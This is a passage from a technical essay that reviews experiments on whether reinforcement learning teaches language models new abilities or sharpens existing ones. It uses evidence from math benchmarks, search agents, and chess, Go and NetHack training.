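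Models can also go beyond the combinations they practiced. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RL on pairs of linked math problems solved linked sets of three with 69.4% accuracy, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78.4% compared with 58.5%. These are averages over single attempts, and the models trained on single problems already solved many of the sets of three, so the gains could be sharpening of abilities the models already had.

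Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) splits the work into two equal halves, while 8 − (2 × (3 + 1)) is a chain of nested steps. After RL, the model could use more numbers than in training and produce structures it hadn't practiced. It learned balanced structures before deeply nested ones, and still had trouble with some of the nested ones. Producing new structures is better evidence of a general skill than a higher score, because memorized solutions wouldn't transfer to them. But the model might have produced those structures occasionally before RL.

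### Rewards for partial progress

Rewarding partial progress may help a model reach a right answer it otherwise never reaches. Clay and colleagues tested this with one AIME problem, which asks for the number of whole-number solutions to an equation. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward only for the correct answer. For another copy, a second language model also gave credit for each of five intermediate results.

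| Starting model | Before RL | Reward for the answer only | Reward for intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Model trained to avoid the answer | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The partial rewards made a large difference, but they didn't produce a new skill in the practical sense. At 3.9% per attempt, the ordinary model had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts. The model that started at zero never reached the answer, though it learned some of the intermediate steps. The researchers also built the reward from the solution to the same problem they tested, so the experiment doesn't show that the model learned to solve similar problems.

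Clay and colleagues got a somewhat better result by rewarding models for writing a particular movie quotation. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote it 0.5% of the time before training. This rose to 10% when only the exact quotation earned a reward, and to nearly 50% when the model also got partial rewards for coming closer to it. A larger model rose from 3.5% to 99.9% without partial rewards. As in Minecraft, the size of the first step that earns a reward seems to matter more than whether the model can reach the final goal before training.

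### More training and more attempts

Longer training might give RL time to build on its early successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which long, carefully controlled RL expanded the set of problems a model could solve. Suqin Yuan and colleagues, however, found that repeating the same problems shrank that set. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training set, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

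Even 20 passes gave the model little practice by the standards of game-playing agents. With eight attempts per pass, it tried each training problem 160 times. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would probably never find a solution to reinforce, unless it got better by practicing on other problems. VPT's Minecraft agent had about 1.3 million episodes to learn a single series of steps. Short RL runs on language models are therefore a poor test of what RL can discover with much more practice.

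### Agents that can search repeatedly

Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more when a model interacts with an environment over several turns. Zhai and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of paragraphs. They varied both the number of attempts and the number of search rounds in each attempt, because some questions can take more than one search. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent may first have to look up who directed the film. If it can search only once, more attempts won't help unless it already knows part of the answer.

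The table compares the model before and after RL, with 64 attempts and up to five rounds per attempt.

| 100 problems of each kind | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|
| Math, without search | 3 | 3 |
| Questions needing two independent searches | 5 | 1 |
| Questions needing one search after another | 5 | 1 |

The RL version's lead on the last kind of question grew with the number of attempts, whereas RL's lead disappeared in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. But the effect is small. If RL made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance 22% of the time. The two kinds of search question together split ten to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The RL training included no math, yet the math results still changed by three problems in each direction.

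The comparison with imitation is somewhat clearer. Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate solutions to the same 200 training questions. On questions that need one search after another, the RL version solved nine that the imitation version couldn't, and the imitation version solved one that the RL version couldn't. The imitation version also did worse than the untrained model. However, the researchers assembled its demonstrations from notes on which paragraphs contain the answer, and demonstrations by a strong agent might have worked better.

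### How much pass@k can show

A model can reach a right answer by luck, especially over many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and 1,024 guesses would include it 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to problems that the models rarely solved. On 25 grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24, and the RL version for 23. On AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, leaving out an unclear case. The base models also caught up with the RL versions in programming, where a random guess will almost never pass all the tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain the main result, although it may affect the count on a few very hard problems.

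Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k much more on tasks with few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include the right answer 90% of the time. Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, let models make eight attempts at multiple-choice logic questions. A Qwen model got about 30% of the test questions wrong on its first try, and the extra attempts produced right answers for only about another 2% of all the questions. The model evidently repeated its wrong answers instead of guessing at random. Pass@k can still be misleading on such tests, but the size of the effect depends on the model.

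Answer format also affects pass@k. Suqin Yuan and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct, even if the model then gave another. This raised the base model's scores on every benchmark. Under a stricter check, a model that has learned from RL where to put its final answer can look as if it has learned math.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how a model solved a problem. An RL version might use a better method than the base model on problems both can solve, and pass@k would count the two as equal. The structures in Countdown reveal such changes, and comparing individual tokens could too.

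### Results at the scale of frontier models

The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and many had 8 billion or fewer. DeepSeek observed the same pattern as Yue and colleagues in one of its own models in 2024, but on only two math benchmarks. To test frontier models directly, researchers would have to give a model the same large number of attempts before and after RL. Final scores aren't enough, because they don't show what the model could already do before RL.

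RL's advantage over imitation could grow or shrink with model size. A larger base model has learned more from its text, so RL has more to elicit. However, *LUMOS* (2026) compares RL with imitation in models of different sizes and finds that RL's advantage shrinks considerably at 32 billion parameters. The paper suggests that RL builds reasoning ability in small models but mainly makes sampling more efficient in large ones. Another explanation is that the test was too easy to show a larger advantage at that size, since the large RL model solved 88% of the grade-school problems.

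On the other hand, a larger model succeeds at hard tasks more often, so RL has more successes to reinforce. Developers can also train it for longer, on more varied tasks, and let it use tools. The small experiments found the most signs of teaching under those conditions. So the finding that short RL on a small model mostly elicits existing skills may not carry over to a long training run on a frontier model.

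### Disagreements about facts and about the word "new"

Further experiments could settle some of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues found almost no problems that only the RL version could solve, while *Flat-RLVR* reports that RL added 5.4%. Repeating both tests with many more attempts would show how many of those additions are real. It is also unclear whether RL can teach a model to chain two skills without any worked examples, and whether long training on varied problems keeps adding solutions or eventually loses as many as it gains.

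Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what an agent can do, but they attribute the gain to more frequent use of strategies the base model already had. Liu would call this moving probability between existing strategies. Clay and colleagues say the model learned a new behavior on the AIME problem, although it already solved the problem about once in 26 attempts.

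Suppose a model can do each of two calculations reliably but combines them correctly only once in 100,000 attempts, and RL raises this to 90%. RL elicited the skill if what matters is where the parts came from, but taught it if what matters is what the model could do before RL in any realistic number of attempts.

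## Language models trained on games by imitation and then reinforcement

In the math experiments, it is hard to know what the base model had already read, and a gain of ten percentage points doesn't correspond to a clear difference in human skill. Games help with both problems because researchers can choose which games a language model learns from, and ratings and ranks show what level of player it resembles. A chess or Go engine can also grade every move. Training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which is behavior cloning on written examples, and continues with RL.

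### Chess models with known training data

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games from Lichess. The training data contained only moves, with no English text. During supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. During reinforcement learning, they solved puzzles and received a reward only if every move of the solution was correct.

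RL raised pass@1 in every run. Pass@16 rose sharply early in RL for a model with only 20 million parameters. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and more training on human games often raised it more than RL did. Yue and colleagues found much the same in math.

A chess position has only a few dozen legal moves, so the team could estimate the probability of every move before and after RL. They first tested whether RL had just lowered the temperature. If so, the new probabilities would follow

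π_RL(a | s) ∝ π_SFT(a | s)^α

with the same α above 1 in every position. The average α did rise during training, so RL sharpened the policy overall. But the formula fit only moderately well, and the best α varied a lot from position to position. RL had evidently also used information about which moves work.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong first choice. Shen and colleagues think this mix of effects explains why pass@16 barely changed.

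The paper concludes that RL does more than sharpen, and describes the moves that RL made more likely as "nearly absent" beforehand. But its limit for "nearly absent" is 5%, which is generous. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a 48% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 93% chance in 64. Finding such a move is not a new skill by the practical definition. Finding one with a probability of 0.001% would be, but the paper's category includes both kinds of move.

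The models' ranking after RL closely matched their ranking at predicting human games before it. The rank correlation between prediction loss and puzzle accuracy had a magnitude of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the amount of RL. Models trained on more human games also improved faster during RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% with a small budget to 32% with a larger one. A language model trained on math texts showed a similar relationship between pretraining and RL.

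RL also led the models to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves.

### When RL stalls for lack of chess knowledge

General-purpose language models start with much less chess training. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with RL on 19,200 puzzle positions. When only the correct move earned a reward, two of the three failed to learn. With a graded reward, based on a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move, the models did better and outperformed copies trained by SFT to name the best move. But their puzzle accuracy leveled off at 25% to 30%, compared with 66.5% for chess programs rated 1800.

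Hwang and colleagues attribute their result to a lack of basic knowledge, which they conclude RL can't supply if pretraining left it out. Before training, none of the models could write down the position that results from one to five given moves, and the versions trained to follow instructions chose the better of two moves only 52% to 54% of the time. Adding 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before RL didn't help.

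Part of the difficulty may have been reading the board. The models received positions in a compact notation that language models often misread, according to Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*. Tang and colleagues added a list of every piece and its square. They also used imitation to teach far more chess. The engine Stockfish solved about 40,000 puzzles, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash explained each solution as if working out the answer itself. A 4-billion-parameter model that had previously solved almost no puzzles learned from these explanations, then trained with RL on other puzzles.

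| Test puzzles | Number | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 51.0% | 65.0% |
| Intermediate | 100 | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| Advanced | 100 | 30.0% | 39.0% |
| Expert | 100 | 26.0% | 22.0% |
| Sampled by theme | 500 | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| All | 900 | 40.9% | 48.1% |

Imitation therefore contributed about 41 points and RL about 7. The model solved only four fewer expert puzzles after RL, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that RL helped there. Tang and colleagues emphasize that their model surpassed Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 40.8%, but it had already matched that score before RL because the explanations contained Stockfish's solutions.

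The amount and form of the demonstrations matter too. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained the instruction-following version of a model that had stalled for Hwang and colleagues. Their best recipe used 120 million tokens of mostly chess data before RL. RL then made the model's moves considerably better and reduced its false statements about the board. Models trained to name a single best move did well after RL, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models trained on lines of four to six moves did about as well and reasoned more consistently.

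RL can also make a model more reliable without making it stronger. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a chess model's accuracy leveled off during RL, but it made fewer illegal moves and stopped announcing false checkmates.

The ceiling of 25% to 30% does not apply to all language models. In tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved more than 75% of the puzzles, though nobody has published their scores from before RL. Puzzle accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a model plays whole games, which are much harder, as *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) points out. Ratings from whole games can be uncertain too. That paper gives ChessLLM, a language model trained on complete games, a rating of 1530, while Hwang and colleagues give it 1788.

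### Learning Go from KataGo's grades

RL produced a much larger gain in Go. For *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the LoGos models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters, on a mix of 10 million positions analyzed by the Go program KataGo, Go commentary, and long solutions to math and programming problems. They then used RL to train the models to choose moves.

A test answer counted as correct if KataGo listed it among the candidate moves for the position. For comparison, Ma and colleagues tested networks that imitate human players of different ranks.

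| Player | Correct |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no special training | 34.3% |
| Imitation of an 18 kyu player, a beginner | 67.4% |
| Imitation of a 1 dan player | 79.7% |
| Imitation of a 9 dan player | 87.8% |
| LoGos after imitation | 60–70% |
| LoGos after RL | 88.1% and 88.6% |

On this test, RL raised the models from about beginner level to the top of the amateur scale, whereas self-play improved AlphaGo's policy network by about one rank. But the test is lenient, since KataGo lists up to ten acceptable moves and even a model imitating a beginner gets two thirds right. It also doesn't measure how bad the wrong moves are.

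LoGos's RL stage was partly another form of imitation, because its reward came from KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. A move earned the most if it was KataGo's first choice, less if it was second or third, and less again if it was further down the list. LoGos received a grade for every move, whereas AlphaGo's policy network learned in its RL stage only from the result of each game.

RL may also have joined two abilities that imitation had taught separately. After SFT, the models could analyze a Go position in a fixed format and could reason at length about math, but when they reasoned at length about Go, they didn't apply what they had learned about the game. Without the Go examples, RL never brought general-purpose models even to the beginner's 67%. When the examples gave the next move without analysis, final accuracy stayed below 50%. A second pass through the Go examples improved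 the model's results before RL but worsened them afterward. Similarly, VPT's house-building clone in Minecraft played better before RL but was not the better starting point for it.

Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, prepared a similar experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini but reported only the model's answers from before training. KataGo graded each answer from 0 to 1, based on the move, the expected continuation and the estimates of who was ahead. Over 70 positions with about 20 attempts each, the best attempt at each position averaged 0.308. When the board held more than 100 stones, most attempts scored close to 0.05, the credit for keeping to the required format, which would give RL little to reinforce. The model's first problem was reading the position, since it confused the colors of the stones even on a board with only four.

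### NetHack agents that choose among programs

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* describes language-model agents that play NetHack by picking from 78 skills, such as exploring, fighting or picking up armor. The researchers wrote the skills as Python programs, and the agents learned when to use them. For the imitation stage, a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, played 1,024 games. The reward in the RL stage was the increase in the game's score.

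The researchers built the agents on Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured both the game score and progress on BALROG, a benchmark for language models that play games. BALROG uses an agent's dungeon and experience levels to estimate how far it got toward winning, based on records of human games.

| Training | Score, Qwen | Progress, Qwen | Dungeon level, Qwen | Score, Llama | Progress, Llama | Dungeon level, Llama |
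|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 216 | 1.5% | 2.45 | 178 | 1.6% | 2.48 |
| Imitation | 626 | 3.4% | 4.70 | 542 | 3.5% | 4.58 |
| RL | 675 | 4.4% | 5.51 | 550 | 3.5% | 4.85 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,016 | 5.3% | 5.86 | 831 | 4.5% | 5.52 |

After imitation, RL raised the score by 62% for Qwen and 53% for Llama. It raised BALROG progress by 54% and 28%, and dungeon depth by 25% and 21%, so it seems to have helped most with the score, which was what it was rewarded for. RL alone did about as well as imitation alone, or better. Agents that start from random weights learn very little in NetHack, but a pretrained language model apparently plays well enough to earn some reward from the beginning.

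The set of actions available to the model mattered more than either kind of training. When Qwen had to use the game's basic commands, RL raised it only from level 1.17 to 1.54. With the skills and no training, it reached level 2.45. A researcher who gave the RL agent skills and the imitation-trained agent only basic commands would credit RL with an improvement that came mostly from the skills.

The earlier kickstarted agent, which is not a language model, scored 10,588 but ended its games on level 2.66 on average. The best language agent got more than twice as deep but scored a tenth as much. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different setups.

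Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained language models with RL on a wide range of games. Their experiments have no imitation stage, so they can't separate the effects of imitation and RL, but they show how sensitive RL is to its settings. In Snake, with the same number of practice games, raising the learning rate fivefold increased the average return from 0.587 to 0.900, but doubling it again made the agent fail almost completely. When RL stalls in a single experiment, the cause may therefore be the settings rather than the method.

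They also trained a model on 100 games and tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning problems. It solved 63.5% of them, more than the base model or versions trained with RL on math or code. The model had therefore learned something more general than how to play those games, although it may have learned to make better use of reasoning it could already do.

### Improving without changing the weights

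An agent can also improve without any change to its weights. In *Agent Plasticity*, each model played ten NetHack games, studied the records, and revised a set of notes, instructions and Python tools for its next games. These files were its only memory of earlier games. After 40 rounds, the average scores had changed as follows.

| Model | Rounds 0–2 | Rounds 36–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 2,000 | About 6,000 |
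| Claude Opus 5 | About 1,500 | About 1,900 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 700 | About 730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 680 | About 800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 570 | About 420 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | About 210 | About 120 |

Only Opus 5.5 improved reliably. In one early game, it died while trying to pray by sending individual keystrokes. It then added a rule to pray only through a program it had written, and in a later game a prayer healed it.

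In chess, Claude Fable 5 wrote its own engine and kept fixing it after losses. Its score against a restricted version of Stockfish rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. Much of this gain presumably came from search, which also made AlphaGo's imitation-trained network far stronger without changing the network itself.

Opus 5.5 tripled its NetHack score this way, while RL multiplied the cloned Qwen agent's score by 1.6. The agents are too different to conclude that notes work better than RL, but a rising score alone doesn't show that a model's weights have improved. To measure what RL adds, researchers have to give the agent the same notes and tools before and after training. The study also doesn't show how much of Opus 5.5's gain came from experience, because it had no comparison agent that used as much computation to revise its files without seeing the results of its games.

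### The argument from AlphaGo to language models

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and the RL researcher Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". Shen and colleagues cite them for the view that learning from interaction and its results can develop abilities beyond imitation, and give AlphaZero as the leading example. The argument is that RL took game programs beyond human play without human data, and language models can also learn from the results of their own attempts, so RL should take them beyond what people have written.

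AlphaGo Zero's results support the first step well, but they came from RL combined with search. AlphaGo Zero learned by copying the moves its own search selected, and AlphaGo also used search when it played move 37. Self-play without search improved AlphaGo's policy network by only about 240 Elo points.

A network trained on search results can learn to pick many of the same moves without searching. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that KataGo's network without search picks the same move as KataGo with search in 74.0% of middle-game positions. Strong amateurs play that move 39.5% of the time. Search still changes the network's move in about one position in four.

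Language models can do something similar by writing out alternatives before they answer. RL made the chess models of Shen and colleagues better at this, but it didn't make them look further ahead. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a closer equivalent of AlphaGo Zero's training. Its model, QUEEN, analyzes the positions after its best candidate moves, combines the results into an explanation of the current position, and trains on that explanation. QUEEN plays as well as a typical grandmaster, but it is connected to an expert chess network, which presumably supplies most of its strength.

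The reinforcement step depends on where the rewards come from. Unlike an opponent in self-play, a set of math problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, and it may be too hard at first. The chess and Go experiments above avoid this problem by using puzzle solutions or an engine's grades. But if the move KataGo rates highest gets the largest reward, a model gets no extra reward for finding a better one. These experiments therefore can't show whether RL could take a language model beyond its teacher.

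Shen and colleagues raise a different objection, that language models can't yet learn to reason from experience alone because they have too many possible outputs and a random model would almost never earn a reward. The failures of RL without SFT in chess and Go support this. But needing human data at the start doesn't limit how good the model can become. AlphaGo Master was first trained to imitate human play and became far stronger than the people it had imitated.

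Hwang and colleagues' conclusion that RL can't supply missing knowledge is too strong as a general claim. AlphaGo Zero also started without that knowledge, but it practiced on 4.9 million games with search, while their language models practiced on 19,200 positions without search. The NetHack agents received 264 updates, or about 135,000 decisions per GPU if each update used one new batch. For the earlier NetHack agents, Wołczyk and colleagues used 500 million steps just to prepare the value network. As in math, short runs that stall are weak evidence of what long ones would do. AlphaGo Zero's success is also weak evidence about language models that train without its search and self-play.

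A more direct test would start with a language model trained on human games, such as one of Shen and colleagues' models, and reward it only for beating copies of itself. Researchers could rate it against people throughout training, with and without written reasoning. If its rating passed that of the best players in its training data, and neither sampling at a low temperature nor more imitation training produced the same gain, RL would have taken the model beyond its human data without copying an engine.
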